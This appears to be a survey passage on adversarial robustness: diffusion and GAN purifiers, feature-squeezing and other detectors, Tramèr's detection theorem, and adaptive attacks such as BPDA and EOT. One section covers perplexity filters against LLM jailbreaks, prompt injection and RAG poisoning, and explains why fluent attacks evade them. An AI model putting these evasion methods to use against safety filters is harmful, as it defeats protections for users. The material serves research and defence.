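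Samangouei and colleagues argued that a sufficiently large and well-trained generator would reproduce natural images almost exactly. They tested Defense-GAN on small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They reported that it worked consistently against FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and C&W, and against black-box attacks that lowered an undefended classifier's accuracy by as much as 70%. They expected the search loop to make gradient attacks difficult, but adaptive attackers later partly overcame this.

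### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned such a model into a purifier called DiffPure, which starts from the input instead of pure noise and has two stages.

In the forward stage, DiffPure shrinks the input x slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

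x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value. As the time t increases from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to nearly 0. The defender chooses a stopping time t*, which sets the amount of noise.

In the reverse stage, the diffusion model carries the noisy image back to t = 0. It relies on the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density of noisy images. The score points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. A neural network s estimates it, and the image follows the equation

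dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

where β(t) is the rate at which the forward stage adds noise, dw is fresh random noise, and time runs backwards. In each step the image grows a little, which undoes the earlier shrinking, then moves along the score and receives a small amount of new noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so a stopping time of 0.1 takes 100 steps. The classifier receives the image that results.

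### Choosing the noise level

The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation but weak enough to leave the picture recognisable. Suppose that pixel values run from −1 to 1, that an object differs from its background by 1.0, and that an attacker changes each value by 0.06, or about eight brightness levels. The table shows the effect of two noise levels.

| | α = 0.9 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
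| Object's contrast after shrinking | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Perturbation after shrinking | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Contrast divided by noise | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Perturbation divided by noise | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At α = 0.9, the object stands out in every pixel, and the perturbation is less than a fifth as strong as the noise. At α = 0.1, the noise is three times as strong as the object's contrast, so fine details disappear along with the perturbation.

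The forward stage shrinks content and perturbation by the same factor, so only the reverse stage can separate them. It can recover a pattern if enough pixels share it. Averaging a block of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of 16, so at α = 0.1 an object that fills the block has a contrast 5.3 times as large as the remaining noise. This is how large shapes survive heavy noise, but an attacker can exploit the same effect. A perturbation that raises the whole block by 0.06 is 2.9 times as large as the remaining noise at α = 0.9, and it looks like ordinary shading, so the diffusion model has no basis for removing it.

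Nie and colleagues describe perturbations as "small local structures", and their choice of noise level depends on this. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where d is the perturbation, C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and on δ, C_s limits the size of the estimated score, and γ is half the total noise rate up to t*. The last two terms grow with the noise, so this result describes the damage that purification can do. It does not show that purification removes anything, because the limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image with α = 0.9, the second term is more than 26, while a change of eight levels in every value has a length of only 3.5.

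Researchers find the best noise level by experiment. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) list results for DiffPure on ImageNet, under PGD with a bound of 4/255, in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. As t* rose from 0.2 to 0.3, robust accuracy increased from 40.6% to 48.2% and clean accuracy fell by about one point. At t* = 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 61.7% and robust accuracy to 41.7%. The best value also varies with the attack, which a defender does not know in advance. For three attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found best values between 0.075 and 0.15.

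### The projection argument

Generative purifiers rely on the same argument. Natural images occupy a tiny region of all possible pixel arrangements, and classifiers are accurate in that region, but adversarial inputs lie outside it. A good generative model produces only images from the region, so replacing an input with a nearby output of the model should bring it back to where the classifier is accurate.

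This argument assumes that adversarial inputs lie outside the natural distribution, but some can lie within it. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy misclassifies one natural image in twenty, and an attacker may be able to steer an input towards one of those errors. A small rotation or change of lighting can also produce an adversarial image that a camera might have taken.

Purification also needs an accurate generative model. For DiffPure, Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the forward stage adds noise. If the distributions became identical, an exact reverse process would turn both into natural images. However, at any useful noise level they are only close, and the reverse process is exact only if the network knows the true score. A real network estimates the score from a finite set of training images, so its estimates may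 be good for typical noisy photographs and poor elsewhere. An attacker can search for inputs where they are poor.

Even a perfect model could produce a natural image of the wrong class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem about the two distributions does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class. The theorem concerns whole populations of images, so if an attacker could turn every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat, the overall distribution might hardly change even though every label would be wrong. With enough noise, the reverse process can change an image's class even without an attacker.

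### What DiffPure first achieved

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. They computed gradients through the purifier and averaged them over 20 random draws (EOT). Storing every reverse step would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. For each of their comparisons, the table shows DiffPure's results beside those of the best adversarially trained network that used no extra training data. All figures are percentages, and the robust accuracies come from 512 test images.

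| Data and classifier | Bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l_infinity, 8/255 | 89.0 | 70.6 | 65.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | l_2, 0.5 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l_infinity, 4/255 | 67.8 | 40.9 | 37.9 |

DiffPure had a larger advantage against attacks that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained against. One such attack, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy against it, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against l_infinity attacks.

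Nie and colleagues also compared generative models for protecting a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. They attacked with BPDA and EOT, using a perturbation bound of 16/255. Accuracy under attack was 10.8% with a GAN that searched for the closest match to the input, much as Defense-GAN does. It was 75.0% with the best GAN-based purifier and 90.6% with DiffPure.

Much of the measured robustness depended on randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the reverse stage, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. The noise may help remove the perturbation, but it may also make the attacker's gradients less reliable, in which case a better attack would lower the measured robustness. Nguyen and colleagues note that the adjoint method gives inexact gradients and can overstate robust accuracy, and later attacks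 with exact gradients reduced the original figures considerably.

Nie and colleagues also acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and that it could not defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### How much of a perturbation must go

Real denoisers change both the perturbation and the photograph, which makes it hard to see what limits them. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) separated these two effects. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs, so they knew each perturbation exactly and could delete part of it while leaving the photograph intact. They then measured how well a ResNet-152, which had 79% accuracy on clean photographs, classified the result.

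They first deleted randomly chosen parts of FGSM perturbations. With a limit of eight levels, deleting half had almost no effect, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. FGSM with a limit of one level already reduced accuracy to 16.4%, which helps explain the small gain, since changing a fifth of the values by eight levels has the same average size as changing all of them by 1.6 levels. A denoiser would have to remove well over 90% of this perturbation to restore most of the accuracy.

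They used wavelets to split PGD perturbations into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. With perturbations limited to one level, removing the low-frequency band raised accuracy to 18%, while removing any single high-frequency band left it at 1 or 2%. With a limit of eight levels, removing the low-frequency band gave only 2% accuracy. Accuracy recovered to at least 70% when they removed the low-frequency band and two of the high-frequency bands. This is a problem for defences that filter out only high frequencies, because even ordinary PGD puts harmful changes in several bands at once.

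Finally, they passed clean and attacked images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into an internal code and reconstructs it. Removing a quarter of the difference between the two codes barely helped. Removing three quarters raised accuracy under PGD to about 48%.

These results do not set a strict limit on purification. Deleting random parts of a perturbation leaves the rest aligned with the classifier's weaknesses, whereas a purifier may disrupt the part it fails to remove. The guided denoiser also adds helpful changes. However, Niu and colleagues computed every perturbation on an undefended classifier. An attacker who knows the denoiser can design a perturbation that it is likely to leave in place.

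### Recent designs

Designers of newer diffusion purifiers try to remove more of the perturbation while keeping more of the picture. Pei and colleagues do this by frequency, using the Fourier transform to write each image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (strength) and a phase (position). In the images they examined, attacks disturbed both amplitude and phase more at high frequencies than at low ones. DiffPure's noise, by contrast, damages all frequencies.

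The purifier FreqPure takes low-frequency information from the input. At each reverse step, it estimates the clean image and replaces the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with the input's. It also keeps the estimate's low-frequency phases within a fixed range of the input's. The diffusion model reconstructs the rest. On ImageNet, FreqPure achieved 71.9% accuracy on clean images and 59.8% under PGD with a bound of 4/255.

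FreqPure's mechanism therefore relies on the frequency form of the pattern assumption. If an attacker alters the low-frequency amplitudes, FreqPure copies the alteration back into the image at every step. Pei and colleagues' attacks could in principle have found such perturbations, because they followed approximate gradients through the purifier. But none concentrated on low frequencies, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that purifiers like theirs are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients are difficult to compute.

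NADD instead adds far more noise. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues got the best robustness with a noise standard deviation of 16, which is 16 times the object's contrast in the example above. With so much noise, an ordinary reverse process could easily produce a picture of something else. NADD prevents this by pulling the image towards a target, which is the input plus a random vector whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is meant to keep the result from copying the attack, and the maximum is meant to preserve the content.

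The pull weakens during the reverse process and stops before the end. When it continued to the final step, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could design a perturbation to exploit the pull.

NADD is also faster than earlier purifiers, taking 1.1 seconds to purify an ImageNet image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for the most robust earlier purifier in the paper's comparison. On ImageNet, it achieved 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a bound of 4/255.

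The next table compares the designs on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and an l_infinity bound of 8/255. The figures for DiffPure and adversarial training come from Nguyen and colleagues. Pei and colleagues report a PGD result for DiffPure that is exactly ten points higher, perhaps because of a misprint in one of the papers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
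| DiffPure | 90.1 | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| FreqPure | 92.2 | 59.4 | 77.4 |
| NADD | 90.2 | 59.5 | 71.1 |
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 |

Both new purifiers are more accurate than the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack but less accurate under PGD. An attacker can choose whichever attack works better, so the relevant figure in each row is the lower one. On that figure, the adversarially trained network is about four points ahead of either purifier, although its clean accuracy is lower.

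## Detectors that look for traces of an attack

A detector scores each input, rejects inputs that score above a threshold, and passes the rest to the model unchanged. An attack that leaves no trace the detector can find therefore reaches the model at full strength.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input raises both. Even a small false positive rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, and a detector flags 85% of attacks and 5% of ordinary images. It raises 85 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

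### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, the detector of Xu and colleagues, can use several simplified ("squeezed") copies of an image at once. The score is the largest disagreement between the model's output on the original and its output on any copy:

score(x) = max over k of ‖f(x) − f(g_k(x))‖₁

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and each g_k is a preprocessor. The score is 0 if all the lists are identical, and 2 if the network is certain of one label for the original and of a different label for a squeezed copy. Xu and colleagues take the maximum because different preprocessors undo different attacks.

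The table gives invented probabilities for the classes cat, dog and fox. All three images show a cat.

| Image | Original | After rounding | After median filter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Weak attack | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.86, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.54 |
| Strong attack | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.44 |

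For the weak attack, the median filter restores the label "cat", and the distance is 0.75 + 0.77 + 0.02 = 1.54. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.14 for CIFAR-10, so the detector would flag this image and pass the clean one. It would also pass the strong attack, because the network labels that image "dog" with or without squeezing.

Xu and colleagues set each threshold using clean images alone, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They tested the detector on eleven attack settings not designed to evade it, and reported results for the attacks that had fooled the classifier.

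| Data | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds differ so much because squeezing barely affects a black-and-white digit but often changes the prediction for a photograph. With a threshold of 1.14, an input can pass even if squeezing changes its label. If the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the original and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the squeezed copy, the labels differ but the score is only 1.0.

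Detection rates for some attacks were also well below the averages. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks, which changed pixels by about four brightness levels, and 55% of successful attacks from FGSM's many-step version, which changed pixels by about two. Xu and colleagues suspected that these attacks make larger changes than the preprocessors can undo.

### Attacks that keep the predictions in agreement

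An attacker who knows about feature squeezing needs an image that the network misclassifies in the same way before and after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for such images with the C&W attack. They ran two copies of the network in parallel, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and followed the gradients of both. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search but included it when computing the score. They kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of the defence.

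The attack succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested. On CIFAR-10, the average l_2 norm of the perturbation rose from 0.21 without a defence to 0.60, which was still hard to see. The attacked images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so the detector rated them as more normal than clean images on average.

Xu and colleagues replied with a test on MNIST, using a better classifier and the much lower threshold of 0.0029. The untargeted attack then succeeded on 68% of images. When they also capped each pixel's change at 0.3 of the brightness range, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on only 1%. They did not repeat the test on colour images, for which they lacked a suitable version of one of the preprocessors.

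Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, filled that gap by strengthening an existing attack. The C&W attack has a confidence setting that determines how far the wrong label's score must exceed the next highest. Xu and colleagues had set it to 10. Sharma and Chen raised it and kept the published detectors and thresholds. The table shows the results of the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10.

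| Confidence setting | Attack success | Average l_2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Many-step FGSM also succeeded on every image when it could change pixels by about 18 levels. These perturbations are larger than the usual limits for CIFAR-10, but Sharma and Chen judged the distortion to be slight. On MNIST, the same attack had to change pixels by 90% of the brightness range and visibly spoiled the digits, so the reply by Xu and colleagues is somewhat persuasive for that dataset. For photographs, however, feature squeezing looks for a trace left mainly by attacks that stop just past the decision boundary. Even the mildest JPEG compression undoes these same attacks.

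### Ten detectors and their traces

Other designers looked for traces in the pixels or inside the network. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. They first ran their own attack, the C&W attack, without accounting for the detector, then adapted it to any detector that the first attack had not already defeated. The last column gives the average l_2 norm of the perturbation the adapted attack needed, compared with the norm needed without a detector.

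| What the detector relies on | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in a retrained network | 98.5% detected on MNIST | 2.26 instead of 2.05 |
| A second network that inspects the image | 98% detected on MNIST | 2.31 instead of 2.05 |
| A second network that inspects inner layers | 81% detected on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 0.23 instead of 0.17 |
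| Unusual weight on the last principal components | Detected on MNIST, no difference on CIFAR-10 | Evades by changing only the first components |
| Discarding the last principal components | No test | Easier than attacking an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 56% detected on CIFAR-10, with 40% false positives | Not needed |
| A statistical difference between two sets of images | No difference found among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
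| Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | Detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 instead of 2.05 on MNIST |
| Unstable predictions when parts of the network are switched off at random (dropout) | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 3.68 instead of 2.05 on MNIST, about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | 80% of barely successful attacks undone | No increase |

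The principal-component detector is a spectral method: it represents each image as a sum of fixed patterns and measures how strongly each one appears. On MNIST, clean and attacked digits differed greatly in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where pixels are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. The last 74 components almost entirely describe these border pixels. An attacker can remove this difference by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

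Other traces depended on the attack. The network that inspects inner layers detected 99% of FGSM examples but did much worse against the C&W attack. The distance-based detector relied on the assumption that attacked images lie far from the training images of their new class, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image scored as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

To adapt the attack to a detector D, Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier as one more class. If Z is the highest of the classifier's ordinary scores, and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the extra class scores

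(D(x) + 1) · Z

When Z is 8, the extra class scores 12 and wins if D(x) is 0.5, but scores 4 and loses if D(x) is −0.5. Any attack that makes the combined network choose the attacker's label therefore also evades the detector.

This approach initially failed against dropout, which still detected 60% of the attacks. The detector's uncertainty score was badly scaled for gradient descent, so Carlini and Wagner instead looked for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network all misclassified in the same way. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Stopping after the first attempt would have made the detector look fairly robust. Dropout did make the attacker's task harder, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only method they had not completely broken, although the perturbations on CIFAR-10 remained invisible.

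Combining detectors helps less than one might expect. Warren He and colleagues combined three of the ten detectors and flagged an image if any of the three did. The average perturbation needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Attacks built to evade one detector often evaded another as well. For example, 96% of those built against the network that inspects images also evaded the distance-based detector.

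### Recent detectors under adaptive attack

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, hypothesise that an adversarial perturbation grows abruptly between a few consecutive layers of the network. They compared clean images with altered versions across 12 combinations of data and model. The difference grew beyond the normal range in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones, so one attacked image in eight lacked the assumed trace. A deployed detector has no clean original to compare with, so theirs looks for indirect signs. Small auxiliary networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the inner layers from the last one, and large errors concentrated in a few layers raise the detector's score.

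Another approach is to train the detector against attacks on itself. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept the classifier fixed and trained a second network, the verifier, to recover the true label from images that fool the classifier and are hard for the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked both networks together. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier. The false positive rate was between 5 and 6% throughout.

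| Data | PGD, l_infinity bound of 8/255 | C&W, l_2 bound of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

Two other l_infinity attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, did no better than PGD. The l_2 attack was far more effective on the two sets of small images, perhaps because of its bound of 3.0. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l_2 norm of about 1.7, so this bound allows much larger changes than the verifier was trained to resist. The same change to a 96 by 96 colour image, the usual size in STL-10, gives a norm of 5.2, which is above the bound.

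Many papers summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A high AUROC on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop an adaptive attacker, who only needs to bring each input's score below one threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for language models that ranked unsafe prompts well in ordinary tests. However, an adaptive attack on two models succeeded on 98% and 94% of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them, although the attack was not designed to lower its score. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, accounts for adaptive attackers by using attacks that target both the classifier and the detector in its final evaluation.

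### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detection has only a limited advantage over classification, even though a detector need not know what an attacked image shows. The proof starts with a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr turns this system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

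1. An attacker changes x into x′, which is at most ε/2 away.
2. The classifier runs the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. The label is correct, because x′ lies within ε of x.
3. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it.
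4. The classifier uses the label of whichever accepted image it finds. That image is at most ε/2 from x′, and x′ is at most ε/2 from x, so it lies within ε of x and its label is correct.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The converse also holds, so a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. However, that detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

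Under the theorem, a claim of robust detection implies a claim about robust classification, though robust detection may still be possible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would yield a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 implied classifiers much more robust than any that existed. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied 67% robust accuracy at an l_2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks.

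The same check makes the results of Vashagh and Razavi-Far look believable. Tramèr's estimate subtracts the rates of ordinary classification errors, false positives and missed attacks from 100%. For CIFAR-10 under PGD this leaves about 30%, far below what the best classifiers achieve at half the distance. That is also modest in practice, since the adversarially trained network in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues kept 63% accuracy under AutoAttack at the full 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. Its clean accuracy was lower, however.

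The main gap in the argument is that the search in step 3 is intractable for a neural network, so a practical detector could exist without an equally practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this offers much hope, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. The theorem also allows for a real benefit from rejecting inputs, since the classifier it constructs is robust only at half the detector's distance. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. One detector had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and one classifier had 39% at 4/255.

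Step 4 requires a distance in which two short steps never add up to a long one. Patch size does not meet this requirement, because two small patches can be in opposite corners of an image, where only a large patch can cover both. The theorem therefore does not cover patch detectors. It also does not apply to attackers who are unaware of the detector, and looking for a simple trace may work well against them.

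### Perplexity filters for text

Some defenders of language models screen prompts for improbable text, much as PixelDefend's designers looked for improbable images. Their usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, which are words or parts of words, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log Pr(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

where Pr is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading those before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. The filter rejects a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

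Some automated attacks on language models produce strings of unrelated tokens. If each token has a probability of 1/50,000, the string's perplexity is 50,000, while fluent text might have a perplexity of 20. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide such a string. Twenty of these tokens after 100 fluent ones give an overall perplexity of only about 74. Defenders therefore also compute perplexity over short windows. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested attacks optimised both to succeed and to have low perplexity. Almost all of them passed the ordinary filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Filtering also rejected about one in ten ordinary prompts, which is a high false positive rate.

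Perplexity measures fluency, not meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three harmless sentences scored by the language model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Reversing the meaning to "This film is bad" raises it to 237, but the typing error in "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045.

A fluent attack is therefore hard for a perplexity filter to detect. In Google's tests, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because they naturally have high perplexity. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) studies malicious passages planted in a database that a language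 model consults. GPT-4 wrote part of each passage, and a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of the clean texts.

The perplexities of attacked and ordinary inputs can overlap almost completely. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the perplexity of 21 inputs before and after one automated attack. The attack raised average perplexity in nine of the inputs and maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity already varied so widely among ordinary inputs that any threshold would have caused many errors.

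## Attacks optimised through the preprocessor

The designers of most early preprocessing defences computed their test attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the preprocessor g instead looks for a perturbation that still works after preprocessing:

maximise L(f(g(x + d)), y) subject to ‖d‖_p ≤ ε

The attacker can still choose every pixel value freely within the same bound as before. Following the gradient is difficult, though, because many preprocessors have no useful one.

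### Why hiding the gradient is not protection

PGD needs to know how the loss responds to each input pixel. By the chain rule, this is

∇L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

The gradient on the right is the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image z. J(x) is the Jacobian of g, a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. If g rounds pixel values, a slight change almost never alters the output, so every entry of J(x) is zero and so is the product. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, and the defended system appears to resist the attack.

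The zero gradient makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not eliminate them. Whether an image within the bound fools the system depends on the value of f(g(x + d)), not its gradient, and rounding to eight levels can turn a change of 8 brightness levels into one of 36.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three causes of hidden gradients. Operations such as rounding and JPEG compression have gradients that are missing or wrong. Random preprocessors have a different gradient on every run, so a step that helps on one run may not help on the next. Purifiers that run a network many times in a row behave like a very deep network, in which gradients can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. The researchers examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical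 proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

A tester can often spot a hidden gradient when attack results break expected patterns. Many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones. Random guessing within the bound should not find adversarial examples that PGD misses. A larger bound should make the attack more successful. With an l_infinity bound of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

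### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

BPDA deals with missing or wrong gradients. A preprocessor that keeps the picture intact has an output close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a very simple Jacobian: each output pixel changes exactly as much as the matching input pixel, and no other pixel affects it. Using this Jacobian in place of J(x) gives

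∇L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(z), y), with z = g(x)

The attacker runs the real preprocessor forwards, computes the classifier's gradient on the result, and applies that gradient directly to the unprocessed image. This treats the preprocessor as the identity function when computing gradients. For rounding, that approximation is right on average, because the output is flat almost everywhere but rises as fast as the input over many steps.

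Suppose a preprocessor rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 20, and an image has two pixels with values 45 and 57. The classifier subtracts the first rounded value from the second and answers "cat" unless the result is negative. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8, in steps of 2. The classifier's gradient indicates that raising the first pixel and lowering the second would reduce the result.

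| Step | Attacked image | After rounding | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 45, 57 | 40, 60 | 20 | cat |
| 1 | 47, 55 | 40, 60 | 20 | cat |
| 2 | 49, 53 | 40, 60 | 20 | cat |
| 3 | 51, 51 | 60, 60 | 0 | cat |
| 4 | 53, 49 | 60, 40 | −20 | dog |

Ordinary PGD would not move from its starting point. With BPDA, the first two steps have no visible effect before the pixels cross the rounding boundary at 50. Rounding helps the attacker here, because without it the difference would have fallen only from 12 to −4.

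In this example the classifier's gradient is the same for every image, but in a real network it depends on the image, so the attacker needs the real preprocessor in the forward pass. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend. Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

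The stand-in can be any differentiable function close to g. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. The identity cannot replace this encoding because the output has a different shape from the input, so the attackers used a version in which the entries change gradually from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 0.031 (about eight brightness levels), BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

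### EOT: averaging over random draws

Against a preprocessor t with random settings, the attacker maximises the average loss over all the settings. EOT uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇L(f(t_i(x)), y)

Here E is the average over all settings, and t_1 to t_n are n random draws. Suppose one pixel's gradient is +3 for half of the settings and −1 for the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel's value. A single draw has the wrong sign half the time, while the average of 30 draws has the wrong sign about 0.3% of the time.

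Xie and colleagues tested their random resizing defence with an attack optimised over 21 fixed settings. The perturbations overfitted to those settings and did not work well on others. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by drawing new random settings at every step. If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker averages gradients from backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) over random draws.

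### Reparameterisation: searching where the preprocessor changes nothing

Some purifiers run a long search of their own, and differentiating through every step of it gives useless gradients. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The purifier has dropped out of the problem, and the attacker runs gradient descent on z.

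For Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image that its generator G can produce, the natural choice for h is G itself. The attacker solves

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² − c · L(f(G(z)), y)

where c sets how much a wrong answer matters compared with staying close to the original. This succeeded for every MNIST digit tested, with an average l_2 norm of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. The projection argument for purifiers assumes that a good generative model produces only images that the classifier gets right. This generator also produced misclassified digits close to the originals.

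However, these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is approximate, so it slightly changes even images that came from the generator, which is enough to stop the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%. The remaining robustness comes from the imprecision of the search. Accuracy would have fallen to 0% with the perfect search that the theory behind the defence calls for.

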